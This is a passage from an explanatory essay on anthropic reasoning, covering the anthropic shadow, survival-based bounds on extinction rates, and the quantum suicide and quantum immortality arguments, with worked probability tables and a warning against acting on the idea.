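Suppose Earth has lasted eleven periods with exactly one eruption, and Q is 0.1. The observed rate is 1/11. Someone who multiplied it by the correction factor of 5.5 would put P at 1/2. The table compares how well P = 1/11 and P = 1/2 account for what Jack knows.

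| What Jack knows | Its probability if P = 1/2 | Its probability if P = 1/11 |
|---|---|---|
| Life has lasted eleven periods | 0.0014 | 0.39 |
| There was exactly one eruption, given that life lasted | 0.39 | 0.099 |
| Both | 0.0005 | 0.039 |

The second row is the basis of the anthropic shadow. Among worlds that survive, one eruption in eleven periods is about what we would expect if P = 1/2, so this row favours the higher value by about 4 to 1. But worlds with P = 1/2 rarely survive that long, so the first row favours the lower value, the observed rate, by about 280 to 1. Together the rows favour the observed rate by about 72 to 1, the same ratio as for a coin that landed heads once in eleven flips.

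Thomas attributes the mistake to base-rate neglect. A negative test is evidence that a patient is healthy, but a patient who was almost certain to have the disease before the test may still have it afterwards. Similarly, the eruption in the rocks is evidence for a high P, but Jack's survival had already made a high P very unlikely.

A formula in the 2010 paper supports Thomas. Ćirković and colleagues extend their model to N possible disasters, of which k happen without causing extinction. The probability of this outcome is the ordinary coin-flipping formula multiplied by a factor that depends only on how deadly the disasters are. However deadly they are, the probability is highest when the chance of each disaster equals the observed rate, k/N.

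The same reasoning applies to disasters that nobody survives. In that case Jack finds no eruptions, and should conclude that P is close to zero. He shouldn't conclude that P is exactly zero, but this has nothing to do with his own survival. The same caution applies to a coin that lands tails 1,000 times in a row, where the chance of heads is probably small but not zero.

### The fate of 2,048 planets

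A larger example shows how often survivors who reason this way go wrong. There are 2,048 inhabited planets. Half of them are safe, and each of the others has a one-in-two chance of being destroyed in every period. The inhabitants know this, but they don't know which kind of planet they live on.

After one period, about 512 of the 1,024 dangerous planets are left. After two, about 256 are left, and after ten, about one. All 1,024 safe planets are still there.

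The inhabitants of the surviving planets can treat their survival as evidence, which puts the probability that their planet is safe at 1,024/1,025, or about 99.9%, and the chance of destruction in the next period at 1 in 2,050. On average, 1,024 out of every 1,025 surviving planets are safe. If the inhabitants ignored their survival, they would still put the probability of safety at 1/2 and the chance of destruction in the next period at 1/4. They would then expect about 256 of every 1,025 surviving planets to be destroyed in that period, when the average loss is half a planet.

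This is the same calculation the robot made about the lever, continued for ten pulls. AIXI can become confident of its own safety in a similar way.

The inhabitants of the one remaining dangerous planet have the same evidence as everyone else and reason just as well. They are also 99.9% confident that they are safe, and they are wrong. Brewer, Lewis and Goodman (2026), in *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning*, point out that any statistical method will mislead people who get unusual data. In ordinary statistics those data are usually hypothetical, but in problems about observers, real people may have them. They also say that if someone lives through a worldwide calamity and doesn't know whether anyone else has, that person's survival is some evidence that a large share of humanity survived.

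The survivors' confidence should also depend on how common safe planets were at the start. Ten periods of survival multiply the odds of safety by 1,024. If there had been a million dangerous planets for every safe one, almost 1,000 dangerous planets would remain for every safe one after ten periods, so survivors should still think their planet is almost certainly dangerous.

### Which observer one is

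That example had both safe and dangerous planets. The problem is harder if all the planets are of the same kind. Suppose that either all 2,048 planets are safe or all are dangerous, perhaps because of some unknown law of physics, and that the two possibilities are equally likely at first. After ten periods, there will be 2,048 inhabited planets in the safe case and about two in the dangerous case. Somebody will probably be around to wonder about the danger either way, so it is no longer obvious that a survivor has learned much.

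Philosophers have proposed rules for such cases. The self-indication assumption gives more weight to a hypothesis the more likely it makes your own existence, which usually means favouring hypotheses with more observers. The self-sampling assumption tells you to reason as if someone had picked you at random from a group of observers, known as the reference class. If every inhabited planet has the same population in every period, the rules give these results:

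| Rule the survivor follows | Probability that the planets are dangerous |
|---|---|
| Self-indication | about 1 in 1,000 |
| Self-sampling from everyone who has lived so far | less than 1 in 100 |
| Self-sampling only from people alive after ten periods | just under 1/2 |

The last row is a real anthropic shadow, since the survivor has learned almost nothing from ten periods of survival. Crisford could recover the shadow in this form only by assuming that there are a great many inhabited planets and that the reference class includes only observers at the same point in their planet's history. Ćirković and colleagues state neither assumption. Crisford finds the second one arbitrary, because on real planets "the same point" could mean 4.5 billion years after the planet formed, or 100,000 years after its inhabitants learned to speak. He also notes that Bostrom, who co-wrote the 2010 paper, had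 said in an earlier book that scientifically respectable conclusions of this kind should not depend much on the choice of reference class.

Brewer and colleagues try to reduce this dependence. Their method multiplies the probability that someone with exactly your memories exists by the probability of picking that person out of the reference class. They conclude that the choice of class makes no substantive difference to the answer, as long as the class is large enough for the question. They don't discuss the anthropic shadow, but the class in the last row looks too small by this standard. The question is how often planets get destroyed, and the class leaves out everyone who lived on a planet that has since been destroyed.

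Thomas avoids choosing between these rules. He relies on the principle that if you know the chance of an event, and your situation is normal, your probability for the event should equal that chance. If Jacob knows that a coin has a 0.4 chance of landing heads, he should expect heads with probability 0.4.

One can apply the principle to Jacob as he is, or to a Jacob with such severe amnesia that he doesn't know which person he is. The two approaches can give conflicting answers if the coin affects how many people exist. Suppose the amnesiac thinks it equally likely that the world contains 10 people or 100. He then learns that he is Jacob. His chance of being Jacob was 1/10 in the small world and 1/100 in the large one, so he should now favour the small world by 10 to 1. Similar reasoning leads to the doomsday argument's conclusion that humanity will probably end sooner than one would otherwise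 think.

Thomas applies the principle to the normal Jacob and accepts whatever follows for the amnesiac. Otherwise, he says, nobody could reason about a coin without first working out how the result would affect the world's population. He expects this to be controversial. Someone who rejects it has so far only a reason to change Jill's estimate, and would need a further argument to show that Jack's should differ from hers.

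Jonas Moss offered such an argument in a comment on Crisford's essay. Moss thought the calculation should treat survival as certain from the start, because nobody can live in a world without observers, though people can live under a green sky. Doing so removes the first row of Jack's table and brings the shadow back. Moss later withdrew the argument. It also implies that someone about to pull the trigger should be indifferent between the two guns, which is hard to defend.

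Turchin (2022), in *A Pin and a Balloon*, defended the shadow two years before Thomas's paper appeared. Turchin accepts that the self-indication assumption favours universes in which planets last longer, but argues that all habitable planets may share a baseline level of danger, even in the best of these universes. This argument doesn't directly bear on Thomas's, which doesn't use the self-indication assumption. A shared baseline may exist, but the evidence for it would have to come from somewhere other than Earth's long survival, because that survival makes a high baseline less likely.

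### How much the published estimates change

In *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* (2019), Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall asked how high the natural risk of extinction could be, given that *Homo sapiens* has lasted at least 200,000 years. If the risk were 1 in 14,000 per year, the species would have had about a one-in-a-million chance of lasting that long. If it were 1 in 87,000, the chance would have been about one in ten. They conclude that the annual risk is almost certainly below 1 in 14,000 and probably below 1 in 87,000.

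They then considered whether the anthropic shadow undermines this conclusion. A species may need a long time to develop science, in which case any species that can date its own fossils will find that it is old. They tried several models of how long this takes. In the simplest, early humans become scientific observers through a single chance event. Even if that event would normally take billions of years, the limits on the risk change by less than a factor of two. To see why, suppose that humans typically died out within 1,000 years. The few who became observers before dying out would have done so very quickly, so they would look back on a much shorter past than humans actually do.

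The bias becomes severe only if science takes a nearly fixed time of almost 200,000 years to develop, with practically no chance of arriving early. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues find this implausible, partly because art and advanced tools appeared in parts of Africa more than 100,000 years before modern behaviour became widespread in Europe and western Asia. They add that an observer in their sense need not be conscious or even alive. A machine that estimates a risk faces the same problem if the size of the risk affects whether it can make the estimate.

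Thomas thinks that even with a fixed delay, the original limits hold once the calculation includes all the evidence. A species that needs 200,000 years to develop science will rarely survive that long when the risk of extinction is high. In his view, Snyder-Beattie and colleagues took it for granted that humans had survived long enough to develop science, and asked only what else humanity's age could show.

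Tegmark and Bostrom looked for a limit on how often catastrophes happen that didn't depend on Earth's survival. Earth formed about 9.1 billion years after the Big Bang, which is fairly late. If catastrophes sterilised regions of space very often, most observers would live on planets that formed much earlier. From this they concluded that the average time between catastrophes is at least 2.5 billion years with 95% confidence, and at least 1.1 billion years with 99.9% confidence. Thomas calculates that counting the time our region has survived since the Big Bang would give a minimum of 4.5 billion years at 95% confidence.

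The correction makes little practical difference in these cases unless science takes a nearly fixed time to develop. It changes the limits by less than a factor of two, and everyone agrees that the natural risk is tiny over a human lifetime. The disagreement is much larger if one follows Ćirković and colleagues in giving no weight to survival when a disaster is certain to be fatal.

### Checking an argument from survival

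The inference from past survival depends on how the sample came about and which population the conclusion is about. The passenger at the harbour can take some comfort from the forty crossings, because few rotten ships last that long. But the passenger can't conclude from all the unbroken records in the harbour that ships rarely sink. Similarly, an astronomer who surveyed the 1,025 remaining planets would find nearly all of them safe, but would be wrong to infer that nearly all planets were safe at the start.

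We should next check whether the argument counts survival exactly once. Multiplying the observed rate by 5.5 effectively leaves survival out, but we could also count it twice. If David's ten people were a random sample, the fact that they all reached 100 is evidence for their diet, but the fact that none had a fatal heart attack before then is not additional evidence.

Past survival may show little about danger, even when someone weighs it correctly. Suppose a man has driven home drunk 500 times, with a 1 in 10,000 chance of dying on each trip. He had a 95% chance of surviving all of them. If the risk had been 1 in a million per trip, his chance would have been 99.95%. His survival therefore hardly helps him tell a small risk from one 100 times larger. It is strong evidence only against risks so high that they would probably have killed him by now.

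Evidence from beyond the Earth can help us estimate risks that we can't infer from our own survival. Astronomers estimate how often stars explode by observing other galaxies, and they estimate the risk that a passing star will disrupt the Earth's orbit from what they know about the Sun's neighbourhood. The Moon preserves its craters far better than the Earth does, although Ćirković and colleagues warn that lunar craters are hard to date and that most of the large ones come from an unusual period about 4 billion years ago. Tegmark and Bostrom point out that none of the Sun's other planets has collapsed into a black hole. This kind of evidence can't help with vacuum decay, because it would arrive at the speed of light and nobody could see it happen elsewhere first.

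Related species and near misses also give evidence about the danger. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues found that their limits fit the extinction rates of other mammals and the fossil record of early humans, including *Homo erectus*, which lasted more than 1.7 million years. They also checked whether humanity barely survived the Toba eruption. If it had, other species should have suffered too, but most great apes show no collapse in numbers at that time.

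A long record of survival is of little use if conditions have changed. The 200,000-year record gives no information about the danger of nuclear weapons, which didn't exist for nearly all of it. Turchin compares the Earth to an overinflated balloon that a pin could burst at any moment, and worries that greenhouse gases might be such a pin. Even if the anthropic shadow doesn't make the Earth likely to be fragile, surviving the old conditions is poor evidence about surviving new ones.

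A seismic survey could warn people on the last dangerous planet of a danger that ten periods of history had not revealed. Suppose the survey detects every dangerous planet but gives a false alarm on one safe planet in 1,000. If people on all 1,025 surviving planets ran it, the alarm would sound on the dangerous planet and on about one safe planet. People who heard it should therefore raise their estimate of the probability that their planet is dangerous from 1 in 1,025 to about one half.

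## Whether surviving a lethal quantum experiment would be evidence for many worlds

The physicist Max Tegmark imagined someone who, unlike the survivors in the last section, knows exactly how great the danger is. This person survives it again and again and draws a conclusion about how many worlds there are. Tegmark's argument is based on the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics.

### Branches and their weights

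Quantum mechanics describes a physical system by its quantum state, which can combine several possibilities. After a photon, a particle of light, meets a half-silvered mirror, its state combines passing through with bouncing off. But a physicist who puts a detector on each side of the mirror finds the photon at only one of them. The usual textbook explanation is that measurement makes the state collapse, at random, to one of the possibilities.

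The American physicist Hugh Everett proposed in 1957 that the quantum state never collapses. The equation that governs the photon also governs the detectors and the physicist watching them, so they all end up in a combined state. In one part of that state, the photon passed through and the physicist sees the first detector respond, while in the other it bounced off and the physicist sees the second one respond. For all practical purposes these parts stop affecting each other, and physicists call them branches, or worlds. In *David Lewis and Schrödinger’s Cat*, a reply to a lecture by Lewis, the philosopher David Papineau (2004) explains that branching spreads at a finite speed from the photon to the detector and then to whoever looks, rather than splitting the whole universe at once.

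Each branch has a weight equal to the probability that ordinary quantum mechanics gives its outcome. If one outcome has a probability of 1/3 and the other 2/3, both branches exist, with weights of 1/3 and 2/3. Weights multiply along a series of measurements, so a branch with one particular series of ten 50:50 results has a weight of 1/1,024. Nobody can feel the weight of their own branch. The physicist Lev Vaidman calls this weight a branch's "measure of existence" in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Many-Worlds Interpretation of Quantum Mechanics* (2002, revised June 2026), and remarks that things look just as bright however small it is.

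If every outcome happens, it is not obvious why a branch's weight should act as a probability. Vaidman answers by imagining an experimenter who takes a sleeping pill before a quantum measurement. While she sleeps, a colleague moves her to room A or room B depending on the result, so she wakes in room A in one branch and in room B in another. In each branch, before opening her eyes, she can wonder which room she is in. Vaidman proposes that the probability she assigns to each room should equal the weight of that branch. Physicists and philosophers still argue about whether this rule follows from the rest of the theory or needs a separate postulate, but nearly everyone who accepts many worlds uses some version of it. Without it, the theory would not predict the statistics found in laboratories.

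### The thought experiment

Suppose an observer, Ruth, is alone in a room with a device. In each round, the device measures a quantum system with two outcomes of equal weight. One outcome does nothing, and the other kills her too quickly for her to notice. If there is only one world, she has a 1/2 chance of surviving each round and a 1/1,024 chance of surviving ten. If there are many worlds, she is certain to be alive in one branch after ten rounds. That branch has a weight of 1/1,024, and she is dead in all the others.

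According to Wilson's *Quantum Immortality and Non-Classical Logic* (2020), several authors came up with the idea independently. One was the physicist Euan Squires, in a 1986 book. *The Costs of Rejecting Quantum Immortality* cites the book's second edition, where Squires concludes that the player of such a game should always expect to survive. Wilson also points out that Everett never formulated the experiment. Eugene Shikhovtsev's biographical sketch reports that Everett firmly believed his theory guaranteed him immortality. But Peter Byrne, who wrote a full biography, thought it unlikely that Everett held this view, according to Skeptophilia's *C'mon, you wanna live forever?* (2025).

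The best-known version comes from Tegmark (1997), in *The Interpretation of Quantum Mechanics*. He was looking for an experiment that could distinguish many worlds from collapse theories using existing technology, and this was the only one he could think of. In his view, if many worlds is true, Ruth is certain to find herself alive after ten rounds, because only a living Ruth has any experiences at that point. If collapse is real, she would almost certainly be dead. So if she survives, she can reject collapse with about 99.9% confidence.

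Tegmark adds that "you can never convince anyone else". In nearly all branches, by weight, Ruth's assistant finds her dead, as he would expect if there were only one world. Tegmark compares her to a dying physicist whom a genie offers the answer to any question, on condition that she tells nobody.

### Ten rounds, described in two ways

Suppose Ruth starts out thinking that many worlds and a single world with collapse are equally likely. Whether her survival should change her mind depends on how she describes it.

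| Ruth's description of her evidence | Its probability if there are many worlds | Its probability if there is one world | Her new probability for many worlds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some successor of mine survives ten rounds | 1 | 1/1,024 | 1,024/1,025, or about 99.9% |
| I am on a branch of weight 1/1,024, the one where I survive | 1/1,024 | 1/1,024 | 1/2 |

In the one-world column, the second description just means that an event with a 1/1,024 chance has happened to Ruth. Updating on the first description multiplies the odds of many worlds by 1,024, while updating on the second leaves them unchanged. Tegmark's 99.9% also depends on giving many worlds a high enough probability beforehand. If Ruth had started at only 1%, updating on the first description would bring her to about 91%.

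Both descriptions are compatible with the same physics. Ruth can use either one and still believe that she is alive, that the device ran ten times, and that survival had a weight or a chance of 1/1,024. The disagreement is over whether she may report her evidence without the weight.

Papineau thinks Ruth may not take her survival as evidence for many worlds. *The Costs of Rejecting Quantum Immortality* summarises his argument by comparing her case to an ordinary measurement. A physicist who measures a particle's spin and gets "up" knows that, if there are many worlds, some version of her was bound to get "up". That gives her no reason to believe in many worlds, since nothing guaranteed that she would be the one to get it. Ruth likewise learns that there is a survivor and that she is the survivor, and the second fact is no more likely if there are many worlds than if there are not.

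A harmless version of the device shows a green or a red light in each round, and Ruth writes down the colours from ten rounds. There are 1,024 possible sequences. Whichever one she writes, some successor of hers was certain to write it if many worlds is true, while its chance in a single world was 1/1,024. If she could use the first kind of description here, any ten colours would make her 99.9% confident of many worlds. She could reach any level of confidence by watching for longer, without even looking at the colours.

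*Multiple Universes and Self-Locating Evidence* (Isaacs, Hawthorne and Russell, 2022) gives a larger-scale example of the same effect. It compares a single universe with a collection of 10¹⁰⁰ universes, and gives the collection a starting probability of one in a million. Someone then reads a 410-page book of random-looking text. If we consider only that someone, somewhere, reads exactly that book, the collection becomes almost certain, because it has so many more places where the book could turn up. Isaacs and colleagues call such results alien, and then ask what changes when readers also consider their own place in the world.

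### White's objection to the multiverse

Roger White had already made an objection like Papineau's in a debate about cosmology. Life seems to depend very delicately on the values of certain constants of nature, which is known as fine-tuning. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fine Tuning* lists the main responses: luck, a better theory still to come, a divine designer, or a multiverse in which conditions vary between universes. According to the multiverse response, if there are enough universes, at least one was likely to permit life, and observers can only find themselves in one that does.

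The philosopher Ian Hacking thought this reasoning resembled a gambler's mistake. A gambler walks up to a table, sees someone roll a double six, and infers that there have probably been many rolls already that night. But the chance of a double six on this roll is 1/36 however many rolls came before it. According to *Is Fine-Tuning Evidence for a Multiverse?*, Hacking was criticising John Wheeler's theory of an oscillating universe, and White later applied the objection to multiverse arguments in general.

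White's version distinguishes general evidence from specific evidence. If you know only that somebody is ill this morning, you have some reason to suspect that Adam got drunk last night. Once you learn that the ill person is you, you no longer have that reason. White thinks that "some universe permits life" is the general fact and "this universe permits life" the specific one, and that the existence of other universes doesn't make the specific fact more likely. Papineau's argument has the same form, with Ruth in place of the universe.

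*The Costs of Rejecting Quantum Immortality* uses this likeness against Papineau. Many philosophers reject White's argument, and if the two arguments succeed or fail together, Papineau has to reject the multiverse explanation of fine-tuning as well. That would be awkward for him and his allies, since he, the physicist Sean Carroll and the philosopher David Wallace have all indicated that they find such explanations viable.

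White's critics have strong replies. Bradley (2009), in *Multiple Universes and Observation Selection Effects*, argues that the evidence depends on how a universe comes to be observed. The gambler would have seen this roll whatever the dice showed, but nobody could have observed this universe if it had been lifeless. Isaacs and colleagues agree with White that we should use the specific evidence, but deny that it is neutral. Suppose two universes have "One" and "Two" stamped on the outside, where their inhabitants can't see. The chance that Universe One permits life doesn't depend on whether Universe Two exists. But an inhabitant doesn't know which of them "this universe" is, so the probability that this universe permits life need not equal the chance that Universe One does. Isaacs and colleagues apply three leading theories of how to reason about one's own place in the world, and on all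 three, life in our universe is evidence for a multiverse.

Even if they are right, the result may not carry over to Ruth. A multiverse adds more attempts at producing a universe with life. If each universe has a 1 in 1,000 chance of permitting life, the expected number with life is 1 among a thousand universes, but only 1/1,000 if there is a single universe. Everett's branches add nothing in this sense, because they divide a total weight of 1. The branches with a living Ruth have a total weight of 1/1,024, which equals her chance of survival in a single world. Counting branches without regard to weight would give a different answer, but it would also give wrong predictions for ordinary experiments whose outcomes have unequal probabilities. So Papineau can consistently reject White's argument and keep his own, as long as he measures branches by weight.

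### Whether "I survived" tells Ruth anything

*The Costs of Rejecting Quantum Immortality* also objects that Papineau needs a strong notion of personal identity. For his argument to work, Ruth must learn something from "I am the survivor" beyond "there is a survivor". The paper asks what that extra fact could be.

One possible answer is that a person who branches has several successors with equal claims to be that person. Derek Parfit, a British philosopher, held that once we know how a person's body and memories continue, there is no further question about which successor is really that person. Vaidman similarly says in the encyclopedia entry that it makes no sense to ask which of the future Levs he will be. If this is right, the word "I", spoken after the tenth round, can refer only to the living Ruth. "I am the survivor" then means that the survivor is the survivor, which she knew without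 the experiment. Her only remaining evidence is that there is a survivor, which was certain if many worlds is true.

This argument does not apply to ordinary measurements. When Ruth sees a green light, another successor sees a red one, so "I am the one who saw green" rules out a real alternative. In terms of the sleeping pill example, someone wakes in each room and can wonder which room it is, whereas with the lethal device nobody wakes in room B.

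David Lewis's theory of identity gives Papineau what he needs. On that view, there were two or more Ruths all along, with identical lives up to the first round, and each was always going to have her own fate. The survivor discovers which Ruth she is. But two people who are alike in every physical and mental respect can differ in this way only if there is some extra fact about who they are that no experiment could detect. Carroll has said that what matters to being a person is continuity of experience, not a mystical essence, and Papineau has cited Parfit favourably. People who adopt many worlds because it adds so little to the physics have a particular reason to avoid positing such facts.

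The reply makes the evidence depend, oddly, on whether the losing Ruth lives long enough to see her result. Suppose the device gives her a red light and one second of life in which to see it. Now there is a successor who sees red, so "I saw green" again rules out a real alternative. By the paper's own reasoning about ordinary measurements, ten green lights should then give Ruth no evidence about many worlds. Without the warning, the same ten green lights multiply the odds by 1,024, although the surviving Ruth remembers the same things. The paper restricts its argument to cases without any delay and leaves the others open. Its model case is vacuum decay, the collapse of space mentioned in the last section, which would give no warning.

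Papineau can also get the tie without any claim about who Ruth is. If, before the first round, she should give her survival a probability of 1/1,024 whichever theory is true, then ordinary updating leaves the odds between the theories unchanged when she survives. Her evidence afterwards then depends on what she should have expected beforehand, which is the subject of the next section. This argument also challenges a compromise that *The Costs of Rejecting Quantum Immortality* allows, in which survival confirms many worlds even though Ruth had no reason to expect to survive.

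### What a bystander should conclude

Ruth's colleague Omar waits outside and opens the door after the tenth round. If there is one world, he has a 1/1,024 chance of finding her alive, and if there are many, the branches in which he finds her alive have a weight of 1/1,024. So if he does find her alive, he should be exactly as confident of many worlds as he was before, and nobody in the debate disagrees.

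The identity argument can't help Omar, because he has successors in every branch, most of whom are looking at a body. Finding Ruth alive therefore rules out many real alternatives for him. It also doesn't help if she tells him that she is now 99.9% sure, because he could have predicted that any Ruth who reasoned like Tegmark would say so, whether there is one world or many.

More trials wouldn't help Omar decide between the theories either. If 1,024 people each went through ten rounds, he would expect about one survivor under either theory. Sagona-Stophel (2023), in *Falsifiable Tests for Theories that Govern How an Individual's Conscious Experience Traverses Everett's Multiverse*, points out that many claims about private experience can't be tested with public evidence for the same reason. He treats quantum immortality as an extra "no death rule" added to quantum mechanics, and compares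 it with an invented rule that makes you less likely to find yourself in branches where you see red. Even if that rule were true of you, other people's reports of red and blue lights would follow the usual statistics. If he is right that immortality needs an extra rule, Ruth's survival would at most support many worlds together with that rule, not many worlds alone.

Omar does have good reason to suspect the device. Suppose he initially thought there was a 1 in 1,000 chance that a hidden fault prevents it from ever working. Finding Ruth alive after ten rounds raises the probability of a fault to about one half, and after twenty rounds to 99.9%. Similarly, if a coin kept landing heads, a commenter on the forum post *No Anthropic Evidence* would examine it closely long before the thousandth toss.

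The fault matters to Ruth too, even if she is entitled to the first description of her evidence. Her chance of surviving in a single world is now at least 1 in 1,000, however long she goes on. Ten rounds multiply the odds of many worlds by about 500 instead of 1,024, and no number of rounds can multiply them by more than 1,000. Tegmark suggests that the observer step aside occasionally to check that the apparatus still works. This would make a fault less likely but couldn't rule one out, so his idea that the observer can reach any desired level of confidence by continuing is too optimistic.

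*The Costs of Rejecting Quantum Immortality* describes an imagined future in which a new theory of physics implies that the world's fusion reactors should trigger vacuum decay within minutes, although they have been running for over twenty years. Vacuum decay would leave no bystanders, so everyone on Earth is in Ruth's position. In the story, scientists eventually conclude that many worlds is true and that the reactors have been destroying nearly all the branches the whole time. Others object that something must be wrong with the new theory, which is what Omar would say. A mistake in the physics is far more likely than one in 1,000, and it would explain the twenty quiet years whether there is one world or many.

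If Omar wants to find out whether there are many worlds, he would do better to look for collapse itself, using experiments that kill nobody and whose results everyone can inspect. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes a test that is possible in principle, in which physicists would reverse a completed measurement, including its effects on the detector, and check whether the branches interfere with each other again. That is far beyond present technology, though physicists have put an acoustic resonator of about 10¹⁶ atoms into a combined state. Some theories of collapse also predict tiny violations of energy conservation, and experiments have ruled out several of these theories.

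## Whether to leave one's own death out of a forecast

Papineau thinks Ruth should give her survival a low probability before the experiment begins. Tegmark thinks that if many worlds is true, she should be certain of it. The argument for certainty goes roughly like this:

1. If many worlds is true, some successor of Ruth's will be alive after the experiment.
2. Nobody experiences being dead.
3. So whatever Ruth experiences next, she will be alive when she experiences it.
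4. So Ruth should expect to survive.

The doubtful step is from line 3 to line 4. Ruth will only ever cash winning lottery tickets, but that gives her no reason to expect her next ticket to win. To reach line 4, she has to condition on survival by dropping the branches where she is dead and rescaling the probabilities of the rest. Wilson takes this step openly, and never calculates a subjective probability over a set of worlds unless the subject exists in all of them.

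The argument gives nobody a reason to risk their life. Even people who accept line 4 have to consider the chance of injury and the people they would leave behind.

### One gamble, two answers

Suppose Ruth has to choose between a safe option, which she scores at 0.6, and a gamble that kills her instantly with probability 1/2. She scores death at 0 and surviving the gamble at 1.

| How Ruth calculates | Value of the gamble | Value of the safe option | Her choice |
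|---|---|---|---|
| She counts every outcome | ½ × 1 + ½ × 0 = 0.5 | 0.6 | Safe option |
| She conditions on survival | (½ × 1) ÷ ½ = 1 | 0.6 | Gamble |

If Ruth conditions on survival, the size of the risk stops mattering. She would value a gamble at 1 even if she had only a one-in-a-million chance of surviving it, and she would prefer it to a safe payment of 0.99.

If Ruth scored death above 0.2, she could count every outcome and still choose the gamble, because she wouldn't mind dying very much. Dropping the death branches, however, has the same effect as scoring death as high as the prize, at 1 if the prize is 1 and at 100 if the prize is 100. Because this implied score rises with the prize, no settled opinion about the value of death explains the difference between the two rows.

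The numbers don't depend on many worlds either. In a single world, 1/2 is Ruth's chance of survival instead of the weight of a branch, and both rows stay the same. *The Costs of Rejecting Quantum Immortality* reports that Wallace, who accepts many worlds, uses this as an objection. He argues that if the point is only that nobody can experience oblivion, then even in a single world nobody should expect to die, which is absurd.

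The paper replies that many worlds guarantees Ruth a successor, whereas in a single world her experience may stop. This difference is real, and it lets Ruth infer that some branch contains a winner, but she still needs a reason to divide by that branch's weight. The extra rule that Sagona-Stophel describes would give her one, but it requires two people to give the same event different probabilities. Omar, waiting outside, must give Ruth's death a probability of 1/2, while Ruth must give it 0.

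### Sudden death and slow death

Tegmark limits his argument to deaths like the one Ruth risks, which a quantum event triggers too fast for her to notice. Mallah (2009), in *Many-Worlds Interpretations Can Not Imply 'Quantum Immortality'*, quotes a later note in which Tegmark explains why he doesn't expect to live forever. If the argument covered every kind of death, he writes, he should expect to become the oldest person on the planet. He thinks it fails for ordinary ageing because people usually die gradually. Brain cells stop working, self-awareness fades, and no sharp line separates branches with an observer from branches without one.

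Mallah objects that a fading Ruth on one branch has no effect on the others. If the branches with a healthy Ruth are enough to make her immortal when the rest have no living Ruth, it is hard to see why they would not be enough when the rest have a barely aware one. Tegmark could answer that Ruth should expect to be one of the many who fade. But someone who conditions on survival at every moment must also do so when she is barely aware, and should then expect to stay that way forever.

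Mallah also argues from people's ordinary ages. Suppose Ruth will live for 80 normal years and then 8,000 more, with no loss of weight. A moment picked at random from her life would have about a 1% chance of falling in the first 80 years, so finding that she is 35 would be strong evidence against the extra 8,000. This argument treats the present moment as a random draw from a whole life, which is as debatable as the choice of reference class in arguments about past catastrophes. An immortal would also be 35 at some point. In *Forever and Again*, Turchin answers a related argument by pointing out that people normally know where they are in time.

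Mallah accepts that some successors might go on forever with less and less weight, but doubts that this should be called immortality. The many-worlds interpretation allows at most this kind of survival.

### Surviving in ruin

The American philosopher David Lewis argued in 2004 that if the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics is true, people should expect to go on living, and that this prospect is terrifying. Turchin quotes a summary by the philosopher István Aranyosi, according to which people should expect to live for ever in "a crippled, more and more damaged state". Suppose an illness kills 90% of patients, leaves 9% with severe and lasting damage, and leaves 1% unharmed. Patients who leave their own death out of the forecast should then put the chance of lasting damage at 90%, because nine in ten survivors have it.

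| Outcome | Ordinary probability | Probability after conditioning on survival |
|---|---|---|
| Death | 90% | 0 |
| Severe, lasting damage | 9% | 90% |
| Full recovery | 1% | 10% |

Conditioning on survival makes full recovery and severe damage each ten times as likely, so severe damage remains the more likely of the two. The damaged patient will then face one illness after another, with no hope of an end.

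Aranyosi tries to soften this conclusion. He thinks that consciousness, not just life, has to continue, so the branching that matters happens before a person loses consciousness. Ruth should then expect to avoid the accident rather than barely survive it. He adds that a badly damaged brain is less able to suffer. Turchin doubts that this is much comfort, because cancer, paralysis and depression can all last a long time without dimming consciousness.

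The chance of injury also changes the value of Ruth's gamble. Suppose it leaves her unharmed with probability 0.5, gravely injured with probability 0.05 and dead with probability 0.45, and she scores grave injury at −4. If she counts every outcome, the gamble is worth 0.3. If she conditions on survival, it is worth 0.3 ÷ 0.55, or about 0.55. The safe option is now better under both methods.

The case for including other people in the calculation is even stronger, because they are still alive on the branches where Ruth dies. Turchin imagines a mother who needs $1,000 for her child's treatment and could enter a lottery that she has a 1 in 10 chance of winning and survives only if she wins. If she enters, her child will be left without the treatment or a mother in nine worlds out of ten.

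*The Costs of Rejecting Quantum Immortality* defends the expectation of survival, but applies it only to the value people get from their own experiences. Suppose Ruth conditions on survival when valuing her own experiences but counts her daughter's loss wherever it occurs. If she weighs that loss as heavily as the prize, the original gamble is worth 1 − ½ × 1 = 0.5, and she should refuse it.

Mallah wrote partly out of fear that people would act on the idea of quantum immortality. Turchin takes the idea much more seriously, but his paper begins with a warning that it is never a reason for suicide, and he urges anyone considering suicide to seek professional help. In many countries, people can call a crisis line at any hour.

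### Why the death branches should count

*The Costs of Rejecting Quantum Immortality* describes two arguments that Carroll, who also accepts many worlds, gives for counting the death branches. The first is that people, while alive, dislike the prospect of sudden oblivion. All the branches are equally real, so the one where Ruth dies is as much in her future as the one where she wins, and she has no reason to ignore it.

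In his other argument, Carroll compares death with losing a bet. If you lose a dollar on this branch, it's no consolation that someone on another branch has won a million, because the two of you are now different people. In the same way, he says, the survivors don't make up for the versions of Ruth who die. The comparison is less convincing when death is instant, because nobody is left on that branch to console. It works better when applied to Ruth before the experiment, since on the deprivation account she stands to lose the good life that the branch would otherwise have contained.

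Papineau contrasts the principle that a rational agent should consider only living successors with the principle that the agent should consider every future branch. He prefers the second because it agrees with how people already make decisions. He argues that if a branch is valuable because it contains Ruth's future experiences, a branch without them must be worth less.

He also thinks that believers rescale too early, a mistake he calls "premature renormalisation". After the experiment, the surviving Ruth can be certain that she survived, but this doesn't entitle her to be certain beforehand, when the branch on which she survives has a weight of only 1/2.

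*The Costs of Rejecting Quantum Immortality* objects that this begs the question. If every outcome happens, no outcome has an objective chance of 1/2, and the two sides disagree about how branch weights should guide a person's expectations. But believers in quantum immortality also use branch weights to work out how likely a survivor is to see a green light or a red one. They set the weights aside only when the outcome is death, and they should explain why death is the exception.

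Wallace and the physicist David Deutsch have tried to prove that a rational agent must weigh outcomes by their branch weights, but Wallace doesn't claim to have a decisive argument against quantum immortality. The paper suggests this is because the proof begins with a set of outcomes for the agent to rank, and a believer can deny that oblivion belongs in the set when Ruth is considering only her own experiences.

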